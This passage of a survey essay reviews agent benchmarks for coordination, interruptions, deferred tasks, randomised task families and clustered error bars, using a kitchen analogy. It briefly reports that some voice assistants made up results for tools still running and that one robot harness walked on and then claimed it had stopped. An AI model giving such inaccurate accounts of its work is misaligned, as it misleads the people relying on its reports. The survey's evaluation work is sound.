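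Agents that work for different people may also have conflicting goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves all users with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their AI jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while the team achieved 30%, or 7% when its agents could not send messages. Agents in larger teams often left the work to others. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

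The simulated clock may have made the team look worse in this environment. All the agents share one clock and act one at a time. Reading and sending messages take no time, but an agent that chooses to wait can move the clock forward by up to an hour for everyone. In a real office, the others could work during that hour, but here it may pass before their next turn. That can rule out the best plans, which start every job within the first 25 minutes. Paliskara and colleagues did not measure this effect separately. It cannot explain the whole result, because the coordinator also did better in two environments where a waiting agent cannot skip time for the rest.

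One of those is the closest match to the one-stove kitchen. Four users each want a correction added to a shared program before a release, but every correction must pass through one or two test machines and there is not time for all of them. The clock advances five minutes after every agent has had a turn. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator 92%. The teams mostly used the machines in the wrong order. Across the two Claude models and three scenarios, teams ordered only 19% to 49% of pairs of corrections by value, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator.

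In a small test with five runs per scenario, the teams reached 97% when every agent was given the priority order and a team leader dropped the least valuable correction. The agents could already do the work, but nobody had decided whose job should go first. A kitchen benchmark in which one model directs every cook doesn't test whether separate agents can agree on that order themselves.

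## Interruptions, resumption and tasks put off until later

In AOS-Bench, new tasks wait in a queue until the agent asks for one, so they never call it away from what it is doing. In a working kitchen, the telephone rings while the cook is stirring, and a customer changes an order that is half finished. Researchers use "interruption" for several different events, and an agent system that handles one of them well may handle another badly. Suppose a cook is making soup:

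| Event | Example | What the cook has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting that the cook's own action created | The soup has to simmer for 20 minutes | Find other work and check the soup |
| A change to the current request | The customer now wants the soup without cream | Revise the plan and undo whatever no longer fits |
| A new task that suspends the old one | Somebody has to sign for a delivery | Stop, sign and return to the soup |
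| A cue for a deferred task | It is six o'clock, when the cook had meant to turn on the oven | Notice the time and remember the oven |

The cook causes the wait for simmering and can plan for it, so it does not count as an interruption here. Robotouille and TimeArena already test this kind of wait. The cook gets a message when the order changes and when the delivery arrives, but not at six o'clock, and so has to keep track of the time while working on the soup.

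### Inserting one task into another

*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents PIFR, a benchmark in which an agent moving through simulated interiors receives a more urgent instruction before it has finished its list. In the paper's example, the agent must fetch food from a refrigerator, fetch a book, and then do a third task. While it is dealing with the refrigerator, it is told to organise the cabinets. It finishes at the refrigerator, goes to the cabinets, then continues with the book. The benchmark itself only requires the agent to walk to the right places, and a task succeeds if the agent stops within 0.25 m of a suitable spot for viewing the target.

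Let *X* be a list of *n* tasks, and let *X*[1:*k*] be the first *k* of them. Inserting a second list *Y* after task *k* gives

*X* ⊕ₖ *Y* = *X*[1:*k*] → *Y* → *X*[*k*+1:*n*],

where the arrow means "followed by". *Y* may itself contain an insertion. With a main list a₁ to a₄ and inserted lists b₁, b₂ and c₁, c₂, the benchmark's three cases could look like this:

- Single: a₁, a₂, **b₁, b₂**, a₃, a₄.
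- Repeated: a₁, **b₁, b₂**, a₂, a₃, **c₁, c₂**, a₄.
- Nested: a₁, a₂, **b₁**, c₁, c₂, **b₂**, a₃, a₄. The agent has to finish the b tasks before it returns to the a tasks.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues built 80,417 such episodes by combining tasks from three older navigation benchmarks, SG3D, HM3D-OVON and GOAT-Bench. They set aside 6,194 for testing and the rest for training. Episodes contain 9.8 tasks on average. About 80% of the training episodes have a single interruption, and the rest are split evenly between repeated and nested interruptions.

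The benchmark reports success over all tasks and, separately, on the first inserted task and the first task after each return. Psychologists also study the return to a task, but they measure how long people take to resume (the resumption lag), while PIFR measures success. The table shows results for the two strongest of five systems, with a single interruption and familiar kinds of target. MTU3D is an existing navigation system, and PIFR-Rank is the researchers' own, with extra training in choosing where to go next.

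| Source of tasks | System | All tasks | First inserted task | First resumed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG3D | MTU3D | 22.6% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| SG3D | PIFR-Rank | 26.7% | 22.5% | 31.4% |
| HM3D-OVON | MTU3D | 49.6% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| HM3D-OVON | PIFR-Rank | 51.7% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| GOAT-Bench | MTU3D | 52.8% | 47.4% | 61.1% |
| GOAT-Bench | PIFR-Rank | 50.0% | 44.9% | 58.2% |

On HM3D-OVON, PIFR-Rank did better overall but worse on resumed tasks, a difference that the overall score alone would hide. The results do not show that returning to a task is difficult. In five of the six rows, the systems did better on the first resumed task than on tasks in general, possibly because they had seen more of the building by then. To measure the effect of an interruption, the researchers would need to run the same tasks without one, and they report no such comparison.

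Repeated and nested interruptions produced no consistent pattern either. PIFR-Rank's success rate on HM3D-OVON fell from 53.8% on the first return to 38.7% on the second, but on GOAT-Bench it rose from 44.0% to 66.0%. On nested SG3D episodes, it succeeded on 1.9% of inner returns and 24.5% of outer ones. Those percentages match 1 and 13 successes in 53 episodes, so some of these groups are probably small.

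### What PIFR leaves out

The new instruction may arrive in the middle of a task, but the agent always finishes that task before it switches. It therefore never has to leave a task half done or decide whether it can safely do so.

After the inserted tasks, the benchmark repeats the agent's next unfinished instruction, so the agent doesn't have to remember that it left a task unfinished or what came next. In the nested case, the software keeps track of the order of return. An agent in PIFR therefore can't forget to return to an interrupted task, as people sometimes do.

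An agent may be unable to tell that it has been interrupted. PIFR-Rank receives only its current instruction, with no future tasks and no label marking the instruction as new or resumed, so it handles an interrupted episode as a series of tasks that arrive one at a time. PIFR therefore mainly tests whether an agent can find the next target from wherever the last task left it. Resumption requires this ability, since an interruption may leave the agent somewhere else, but it involves neither memory nor judgement about priorities.

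The results also provide little evidence about general-purpose language models, because the five systems are specialised for navigation and one of them, R2F, uses no language model. A harder version of the test could give the agent the whole list at the start, interrupt it halfway to a target and give it no reminder to return.

### Stopping in the middle of an action

In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interrupt a robot while it is walking. HODAgent is a harness that runs listening, planning, acting and memory as separate modules, so the robot can take in a new request before finishing its current movement. The researchers tested it in 22 simulated indoor scenes, including reception halls and a car showroom, where the robot guides a visitor, played by another language model, to two or three places.

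In 15 of the 164 cases, the visitor tells the robot to stop while it is on its way somewhere. The robot must cancel the movement, say that it has stopped without claiming to have arrived, and wait. When the visitor asks it to continue, it must go on to its original destination. The robot therefore has to remember the destination, but it doesn't have to decide when to resume.

Chen and colleagues compare HODAgent with ReAct, the simpler harness that Robotouille also used. In one case, the visitor asked each robot to stop while it was on its way to the entrance of a reception hall. HODAgent's robot stopped and waited, but ReAct's robot walked on to the entrance and only then confirmed that it had stopped. Both robots passed the rule-based check, which tests whether the robot reached the right places and gave its final report. ReAct failed only because a second check, in which a language model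 judges the service, took the ignored command into account.

With Qwen3.6-27B, HODAgent passed both checks in 91.5% of all cases and ReAct in 72.6%, a difference of 31 cases. Only 15 cases contain an interruption, so even if HODAgent had passed all 15 and ReAct none, more than half of the difference would have had other causes, such as better reports at the end of a tour.

Walking is also easy to interrupt, since a robot can stop almost anywhere and lose nothing. None of the 15 cases requires the robot to make the situation safe before it stops, as a cook would have to when interrupted while pouring hot oil or heating a pan.

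### Changed requests

After the interruption, the visitor in those 15 cases still wants to go to the same place. Users often change what they want, and the most detailed evidence on this comes from web browsing. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench from 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or managing an online shop. They rewrote each task in three ways:

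- Addition: the user leaves out a detail at first and supplies it later.
- Revision: the user gives a wrong detail and then corrects it.
- Retraction: the user asks for something extra and then withdraws it.

In each case, the first request and the later message together make up the original task. By default, the message arrives after the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took on the first request alone.

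One user wanted to compare the times for walking and driving to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had already entered a starting point in the map when the user added that the journey should begin at Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh. In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it compared the wrong journeys. In a successful run, it changed the starting point and calculated both routes again. The hard part was working out which of its earlier actions the message had made wrong.

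After one addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 more actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Most successes came within the first ten actions. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

In InterruptBench, agents scored higher when they were interrupted more often. On tasks that needed several corrections or additions, Opus 4.5 succeeded 5% of the time with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Scores rose because the researchers made every message necessary. An agent that receives no message works from an incomplete or mistaken request but is still scored on what the user finally wanted. InterruptBench therefore measures whether agents use new information, not how much the interruption itself hurts their performance. Measuring that would require a run in which the user states the whole request correctly at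 the start.

Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through, and on 57% when it came at 80%. They conclude that weaker models do worse when the change comes late, because more of their earlier work is out of date. The evidence for this is doubtful because the published scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on all five websites at three of the four points tested, which is almost certainly a copying error.

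An addition changed the average number of actions by less than one, but its effect on the amount of reasoning varied widely by model. Haiku generated about 1,700 more tokens per task than without the message, and Opus about 140 more. At 20 milliseconds per token, the extra reasoning would take 3 seconds for Opus and 34 seconds for Haiku, a delay that could matter when food is on the stove.

Voice assistants provide a better test of how much a changed request worsens performance. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial assistants that can listen while they speak, in everyday situations that include cooking and household management. The user makes five requests, and for each one the assistant starts a software tool that takes between 5 and 60 seconds to run. While the tools are running, the user asks for one result first, withdraws a request or adds a sixth.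 Each scenario also has a version in which the user changes nothing.

When the user changed nothing, the assistants reported every required result in 80% of conversations on average. This fell to 74% when the user withdrew a request, 68% when the user changed the priority and 59% when the user added a request. Part of the drop to 59% may be due to having a sixth result to report rather than to the change itself. Withdrawing a request left only four results to report, and the assistants still did slightly worse than with no change, but with 100 conversations in each condition this difference could easily be chance.

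The assistants often handled the new request better than they remembered the old ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live reported the added result every time but all six results only half the time. After a change, Gemini and Grok Voice 3.0 sometimes made up results for tools that were still running. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in Robotouille when it assumed that any meat on a stove was cooked.

### Returning without a reminder

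He and colleagues also interrupted the assistants while they read out a list of five results. The user either asks for a pause and later comes back, or asks a question about the results. The assistant has instructions to resume in both cases, but after a question it has to remember to do so by itself, since the user already has an answer and may say nothing more.

| Assistant | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Results omitted after a question |
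|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 7% |
| Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 61% |
| Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 66% |

Every assistant resumed less often after a question, and the average fell from 74% to 49%. All of them answered the question, so they would have received full marks if only the inserted task had been scored. The experiment is much closer to what PIFR is meant to test, because nobody repeats the unfinished instruction. But each percentage is based on only 20 cases, and GPT Live ran in real time with a separate reasoning model, so its lead may partly reflect a different set-up.

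An assistant may also resume from the wrong point. After a pause, Gemini resumed 90% of the time but left out 43% of the results. One likely cause is that an assistant sends speech to the user's device faster than the device plays it. If the assistant assumes the user has heard everything it sent, it skips the part that the interruption cut off. A kitchen agent could make the same mistake by treating a command to add salt as proof that the salt is in the soup.

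Some interruptions call for no change. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) interrupts an assistant mid-sentence in six ways, including with a correction, an objection, a change of topic or an "mm-hm". The right response to "mm-hm" is to carry on from the same word, without starting again or moving to another step. OpenAI's audio models did this between 7% and 31% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did it 62% to 68% of the time, but its newer Gemini 3 models only 13% to 32%. The test cuts off the transcript exactly where the user interrupted, so the models did not have to work out how much the user had heard.

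Gemini's decline between versions suggests that a model can improve generally without handling interruptions well. Salimi and colleagues also found that the models that advanced the user's task most often were not always the best at recovering from interruptions. GPT Realtime 2 advanced the task more often than the original GPT Realtime but met all the criteria for a good recovery less often (62% against 68%), though the margins of error overlap.

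### Remembering to do something later

A deferred task requires the agent to start something at the right moment, often with no message to prompt it, rather than return to something it left. To test this kind of prospective memory in people, psychologists use Virtual Week, a board game in which players move through seven days and have to remember errands along the way. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts the game into a text-based test for agents.

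PM-Bench has 80 steps, 10 to 13 for each simulated day, and 81 scored tasks. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to carry on with its day. It also sees a menu of possible actions and may select any that are due. Some of the actions are decoys. The deferred tasks take several forms:

- Some depend on the time, such as sending an email to the library at 11:50.
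- Others depend on an event in the scene, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast.
- Fifteen depend on a hidden channel that the agent has to check, such as its email, its bank balance or an appointment website. The clock is hidden too.
- Seven come up on one day but fall due on a later one.

Users also cancel, replace or reschedule tasks 11 times during the week. Liu and Gabriel confirmed that a scripted player can complete all the valid tasks on time if it checks every necessary channel.

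The main score is F1, which penalises both forgetting and acting at the wrong moment. Let *TP* be the number of due tasks the agent performed, *FP* the number of actions it took that were not due (false alarms), and *FN* the number of due tasks it missed:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Suppose three tasks are due. An agent that performs two of them and nothing else scores 4/(4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. An agent that performs one due task and one irrelevant action scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. PM-Bench sums the counts over the whole week before applying the formula.

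Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight set-ups each. In some, the agent kept a to-do list or received periodic reminders to consider checking the channels. In another, a coordinator worked with three subagents that suggested what to check. Two others reused the subagents' evidence but decided by vote. The F1 scores below are averages over the eight models, and the counts are totals. The last column combines the paper's separate rates for the hidden channels other than the clock.

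| Set-up | F1 | False alarms | Channel checks | Hidden-channel tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 60.0% | 199 | 106 | 3% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 | 2% |
| Reminders if the agent wants them | 65.1% | 178 | 130 | 10% |
| Reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 | 11% |
| Reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 | 16% |
| Coordinator and subagents | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 | 5% |
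| Majority vote of subagents | 37.2% | 655 | 1,661 | 17% |
| Unanimous vote of subagents | 35.3% | 279 | 1,661 | 3% |

The 65.1% that the paper's abstract gives as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent is the average over all eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1% in that set-up, the best result of any run. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no support.

With a reminder every 30 minutes, agents completed more of the tasks that required them to look at the clock (60%, up from 46% without support) and more of the hidden-channel tasks. They also raised more than twice as many false alarms, so their average F1 fell. Reminders apparently made the agents more likely to act in general, but not much better at recognising when a task was due.

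Optional reminders had the highest average score, but their lead depends on one model, Qwen3-8B, and each model ran only once in each set-up, on the same simulated week. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, scored 72% with optional reminders and 42% without support. With optional reminders, it beat versions of the same model two and four times its size by more than 20 points. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list would have the highest average, at 65.0% against 64.1% for optional reminders.

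### Why agents missed the hidden cues

Agents without support made 106 checks in eight simulated weeks, or about 13 a week. That is far too few for 11 channels and 26 time-dependent tasks, and much more checking would have improved their scores. PM-Bench records the number of checks but doesn't penalise them, so an agent could check every channel at every step, 880 times in all, without lowering its F1. In a real job each check takes time, and a sensible worker would check the laundry less often than the clock, but the benchmark doesn't test that judgement.

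The coordinator completed only 5% of the hidden-channel tasks, even though its subagents prompted about 208 checks per week. A majority vote on the same evidence completed 17%, so the coordinator often failed to act when it had seen, or could have seen, that a task was due. Across all set-ups, agents completed at most half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day and 47% of those affected by a change. In one run, GPT-5.4 performed an action that the current scene called for but omitted another, due at the same step, that it had learned about earlier.

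In other respects PM-Bench is easier than real prospective memory. The menu shows the wording of the active tasks at every step, mixed with decoys. An agent that has forgotten about the antibiotic will see "Take antibiotic at breakfast" while it is making breakfast, so it has to recognise the task but not recall it. Any of the three ways to carry on with the day is acceptable, because the evaluator checks only that the agent has chosen one. The agent therefore has much more attention to spare than a cook who must remember the oven while finishing a sauce. Time advances only when the agent makes its choice, so slow thinking cannot make it late, as it can in Gaia2.

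The instructions may have contributed to the false alarms. They allow the agent to act when it is unsure, although a wrong guess lowers its score. It would score better by guessing only when the task is reasonably likely to be due, but the wording might lead it to guess more often.

Liu and Gabriel did not test any people, so it is unknown whether a person would score higher or lower than 79.1%. Having a few dozen people play the same 80 steps would answer this, and the researchers have already built an interface that a person could use. Results from the original board game would not, because its tasks and scoring differ.

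### Keeping the list outside the model

Ordinary software can do much of what PM-Bench measures. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a harness that stores each intention as a record with fixed fields. Program code keeps track of the records over time, and the language model only has to connect them with what is happening in the scene. The paper reports the best result so far on PM-Bench, and small models with this harness beat the large models in Liu and Gabriel's set-ups.

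An external store of reminders, such as a phone's alarm, can make an assistant more reliable at tasks put off until later. Researchers who want to measure the model's own ability would also have to report results without the store, just as they would have to report scheduling results without a constraint solver.

An agent that keeps its task list in software still has to decide whether a cue calls for action. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) presents PRO-MEMORY, a system that first uses cues to find intentions that may be relevant and then decides whether to act on them. The paper reports that PRO-MEMORY performed better than existing memory methods on delayed tasks and made few unnecessary interventions. This approach addresses a problem seen in PM-Bench, where agents that noticed more also acted more often at the wrong time, and reminders made this worse.

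In all these tests, somebody has stated the deferred task. *ProMemAgent* (2026) deals with intentions that nobody has stated. For example, a person might notice in the morning that the milk has run out and walk past a shop in the evening. A helpful agent would mention the milk, even though its task list has no entry for buying it. The shop may have little in common with the earlier scene in the kitchen, so a search for similar memories could miss that scene. ProMemAgent therefore stores possible future cues and links between events when it first records them. An evaluator would have to decide which reminders the person would have wanted, whereas an evaluator using PM-Bench can look up which tasks are due.

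### A simulated first day at work

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these demands in Trainee-Bench, a simulated workplace where the agent is a new intern. Each of its 50 scenarios has two to six tasks, such as auditing transactions, planning an advertising campaign or monitoring a website. The tasks have different deadlines and are spread along a timeline.

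A scheduled meeting is both a deferred task and an interruption. The agent has to remember the time, stop work to attend, and then resume. Some assignments come up only during the meeting, so an agent that misses it may never hear of them. The agent also starts without some information it needs, such as a password or an instruction that a colleague knows, and has to ask for it or search the files.

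GLM-5 did best, completing 45% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 35%. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet each completed 23%. A second score gives partial credit. Each task has several checkpoints, and the score for a scenario is

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ (checkpoints passed in task *i*) / (checkpoints in task *i*),

where *N* is the number of tasks. GLM-5 averaged 0.72 on this measure.

Neither score isolates the effect of interruptions. An agent may fail because it forgot to return to an audit, or because it never asked for the password the audit required. The harness could also cause the failure, since it summarizes the agent's history once it becomes too long, and the summary may leave out where the agent stopped. The formula also gives every task the same weight. In a scenario with four independent tasks, an agent that misses an important meeting but does the other three perfectly scores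 0.75, the same as one that skips only a routine file check.

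## Randomised task families

A task family is a set of instances that share a template and differ in their details, which a program usually picks at random. A fixed set of tasks makes comparison simple, but an agent may succeed only because its training data included the solutions. New instances make this less likely. Liu and Gabriel tested every model on the same week of PM-Bench, although their software can generate other weeks.

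### From a template to an instance

The template sets what every instance has in common, such as the goal of making a lettuce and cheese sandwich. A seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, determines the rest, such as where the bread is. The same seed always gives the same instance, so other researchers can reproduce it. The program should also check that the instance has a solution and find a reference solution, ideally the shortest, to use in scoring.

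In Robotouille, the template is a file that lists at least the objects the goal requires. The generator moves these objects and adds new ones, so the necessary ingredients are always in the kitchen. Because there may be spare bread and several tables, the goal can't require one particular slice. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore write goals as conditions. For a lettuce and cheese sandwich, one slice of bread must lie directly on a table, another must be at the same table with nothing on top of it, and the lettuce and cheese must be there too, in either order.

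Robotouille bases each instance's step limit on the optimal number of steps for that instance. If every kitchen had the same limit, an agent might fail only because the generator had put bread on a stove the agent needed, and moving the bread took extra steps.

PM-Bench's generator makes a week at a time. It picks seven types of day, such as one full of meetings or chores, and gives each an irregular timetable. Each day gets four routine tasks, two to four tasks cued by events in the story, one or two unusual errands, one to three tasks that depend on a hidden channel, and 10 to 12 decoys. The generator then adds tasks that come up on one day and fall due on another, and cancels or changes some existing ones.

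Random choices can produce an impossible week. The laundry might finish before it has started, a change might move a task to a time that has already passed, or two tasks might each have to wait for the other. PM-Bench uses rejection sampling, discarding any week that fails a check and generating another. In the final check, the scripted player from the previous section must complete the week without missing a task.

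Rejection sampling also changes the mix of weeks. Suppose half of the candidate weeks involve rescheduling one task and the other half involve rescheduling three. If 80% of the one-task weeks pass the checks but only 20% of the three-task weeks do, then 80% of the accepted weeks are one-task weeks. Complicated weeks become less common without anyone intending it. Researchers can detect this by comparing the accepted weeks with the rejected ones.

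### What can vary

How much a new instance tests depends on which details have changed.

| What varies | Example in a kitchen | What an agent could still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: names and layout | The lettuce is in a different place | A memorised recipe |
| Parameters: durations and arrival times | A patty takes 8 minutes instead of 3 | A fixed habit, such as starting the slowest job first |
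| Structure: dependencies and resources | There is one stove instead of two | Knowledge of how kitchens usually work |
| Rules: what actions require and do | Cooked food burns after 2 minutes | Skills that are useful only in kitchens |

Robotouille's shuffling makes mostly superficial changes. It prevents an agent from repeating a memorised list of moves, but not from reusing a recipe. The GiG harness, for example, did better with stored examples of successful runs from other layouts. PM-Bench also makes a superficial change by reshuffling its action labels every day so that an agent can't learn what "task 7" means.

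Varying a parameter adds little if the best decision stays the same. In the earlier kitchen with one stove, the fish needed 3 minutes on the stove and 8 minutes of boning and plating, and the patty 10 minutes on the stove and 1 minute of assembly. If boning and plating take *t* minutes instead of 8, frying the fish first gives a makespan of 14 minutes for *t* up to 11, while frying the patty first gives 13 + *t* minutes. The fish should therefore go first unless *t* is less than 1.

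An agent that always fries the fish first makes the right choice in every instance if the generator draws *t* from between 5 and 10 minutes, but in only half of them if it draws *t* evenly from between 0 and 2 minutes. Before testing any models, researchers can run a few simple agents that each follow a fixed habit like this one. If one habit solves nearly every instance, the instances differ too little in what they require.

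### Changing names and appearances

Planning problems without a simulated body provide the clearest test of how much models depend on names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They then replaced every name with a random string. Conventional planning software is unaffected by this change because it doesn't use the meaning of names.

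| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

A drop doesn't prove that a model had memorised solutions, because words such as "truck" and "drive" are useful hints about how a problem works. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains despite the random strings, so it could have recalled familiar strategies for them, but it never recognised the other four. It lost a net seven problems in each group, so recognition seems to have made little difference, which is some evidence against memorisation.

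The random strings did lengthen Gemini's reasoning, sometimes to its limit of 65,536 tokens. At 20 milliseconds per token, reaching that limit takes about 22 minutes. Random strings could therefore lower the score much more in a kitchen whose clock runs while the model thinks.

Appearance matters more when a model has to move a robot arm. LIBERO is a benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks for a simulated arm, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests the same tasks with changes to the lighting, camera, layout, wording and other details. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports on a model that succeeded on 96.75% of attempts at the original tasks and 80.03% of the 10,030 altered versions. It succeeded about 95% of the time with new lighting and about 94% with new backgrounds, but only 66% when the camera was moved and 61% when the arm started in a different position. Some kinds of change may have been harder than others,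 but a benchmark that varied only lighting and backgrounds would have made the model look almost completely robust.

Robustness to a surface change can also be misleading. The models in *LIBERO-Plus* seemed robust to reworded instructions. But when *LIBERO-Plus* replaced the goal, the models continued with the original task, and their success rate fell nearly to zero. Rewording apparently had little effect because the models made little use of the instructions.

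### Changing the task

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found a similar collapse. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks failed almost completely when the researchers moved objects or slightly changed the task. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time while OpenVLA and π0 never did, a difference the original benchmark had not shown.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, compared their own model with π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task. Their model, based on Qwen3.8-27B, had learned by attempting the tasks and being rewarded for success, and it reasons in text before each movement. The scores for π0.5 come from earlier work.

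| Test | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Same task with objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |

On the original tasks, π0.5 was ahead by 22.5 points. When the instruction changed, it tended to perform the task it had learned in that scene. It kept its lead when the researchers only reworded the instruction or restyled the objects, so those two tests alone would have led to the opposite conclusion about which model generalises better. The models differ in more than their training method, so the comparison doesn't show that learning from demonstrations caused the problem.

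Whether a change to a task is superficial depends on what the agent has to do differently. Swapping two objects is superficial for a model that only plans, because the steps stay the same, but a model that controls an arm has to move differently.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents three altered copies of 274 household tasks in ALFWorld. One copy moves objects, another adds similar objects as distractors, and a third changes what an action requires, so that the agent may have to clear a surface before putting anything on it. Each copy changes only one thing, so researchers can trace a drop in score to that change.

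One study compared a model trained only to complete tasks with one also trained to explore. The versions built from Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.4% and 96.9% respectively on the original tasks. On the altered copies, the task-only model did substantially worse, while the one that could explore beforehand lost the least. Failed attempts suggest that the difference came from how the models handled errors. The task-only model often repeated actions that had failed and never recovered from an error, whereas the other recovered 20.1% of the time. In one attempt, the task-only model tried to cool a mug with the fridge while standing somewhere else, then repeated the command until it had used all 100 steps.

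Changing a rule is a fair test only if the agent can discover the new rule. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had models explore for up to 100 steps and write notes, which were then given to a small model that carried out the tasks. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the small model's success rate in ALFWorld by 6.3 points, while notes from Qwen2.5-7B lowered it by 0.3 points. Benchmarks with unfamiliar rules should therefore state whether the agent may explore before the scored attempt begins.

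An agent may cope with one change to a task but fail when there are two. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) had models translate block-stacking problems into formal specifications for a solver. Renaming the objects alone did little harm, but adding constraints as well cut the success rate by at least two-thirds for all four models and both translation methods.

These experiments provide less evidence about parameters because none of them varied durations or deadlines. Robotouille's matched comparison did change a duration. GPT-4o did worse with the usual cooking delay than with instant cooking, though chance could explain the difference.

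### Generated kitchens and real jobs

A generator can produce any number of kitchens, but only from the possibilities its designers included. Robotouille's generator can shuffle the ingredients, but it will not produce a broken stove or a customer who cancels an order. An agent's average score over many seeds estimates how well it would do in new kitchens from the same generator. That average gives little evidence of how the agent would do in a real restaurant unless the generator produces the same situations as the restaurant, about as often.

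Field studies could supply some of this information. For example, Ballermann and colleagues timed thousands of hospital tasks, and a simulated ward could draw its durations from those records. The records would be less useful for rare events, which may matter most, because even a long study would include few of them.

Solvability checks also remove situations that are common at work, such as double bookings and errands that nobody can finish. A good worker notices these problems and tells somebody. PM-Bench reasonably discards weeks that contain them, so that a missed task is the agent's failure and not a fault in the benchmark. A benchmark could instead keep some impossible instances, mark them as such and give credit to agents that report the problem.

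### How much 100 runs can tell us

Robotouille's synchronous dataset has 10 tasks with 10 instances each, and GPT-4o with ReAct solved 47 of the 100. If these were 100 independent trials, the standard error, which indicates how far a score is likely to be from its long-run value, would be

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

But instances of the same task are not independent. An agent that misunderstands how to assemble a burger will probably fail in most of the burger kitchens. Statisticians describe this with the correlation *ρ* between results within a task. With *m* instances per task, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

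*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If the correlation is 0.5, then *D* = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 100 runs then carry as much information as 100/5.5 ≈ 18 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 5 × √5.5 ≈ 12 points. A 95% confidence interval would be roughly 24% to 70%.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. GPT-4o's success rates on the ten tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, which suggests a correlation nearer 0.15, although ten tasks are too few to estimate it well.

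| Correlation within tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent runs) | 1 | 100 | 5 points |
| 0.15 (estimated from the results) | 2.35 | 43 | 8 points |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 5.5 | 18 | 12 points |

The larger errors apply if we treat the ten tasks as a sample of the recipes the benchmark might have included. If we care only about those ten recipes, we can ignore the differences between them, and the standard error is 4 to 5 points.

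Generating more kitchens for the same recipes soon adds little information. With *k* tasks and *m* kitchens per task, the equivalent number of independent runs is *km*/*D*, which cannot exceed *k*/*ρ* however large *m* is. At a correlation of 0.5, ten tasks give the equivalent of at most 20 independent runs, even with a million kitchens each. A hundred different tasks with one kitchen each would give 100.

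Large differences still stand out after this correction. Even with a correlation of 0.5 in both datasets, the gap between GPT-4o's synchronous and asynchronous scores is 36 points, with a standard error of about 14. A 10-point difference between two harnesses would be much less certain, although comparing them task by task would remove some of the uncertainty because both run the same easy and hard recipes.

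Clustering also affects comparisons between models and conventional software. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and the best conventional planner solved 234. But Gemini led in four domains and trailed in the other four, by 3 to 21 problems out of 45. A different choice of domains could easily have reversed the ranking.

Researchers can calculate suitable error bars with the bootstrap. They draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep all the instances of each task they draw. They recalculate the score for each of many such draws and measure how much it varies. Zhu and colleagues did this with whole workloads in AOS-Bench.

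No such calculation can show how much PM-Bench scores vary between weeks, because Liu and Gabriel report only one week. That week has many scored tasks, but they share a timetable and a set of cues. Some parts are also very small, since the published success rates imply that only one task depended on the course website and only one on the status of a shipment. The best scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were only 0.2 points apart, a difference that another seed might reverse. Running the same models on 10 or 20 generated weeks would measure this variation.

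### Right every time

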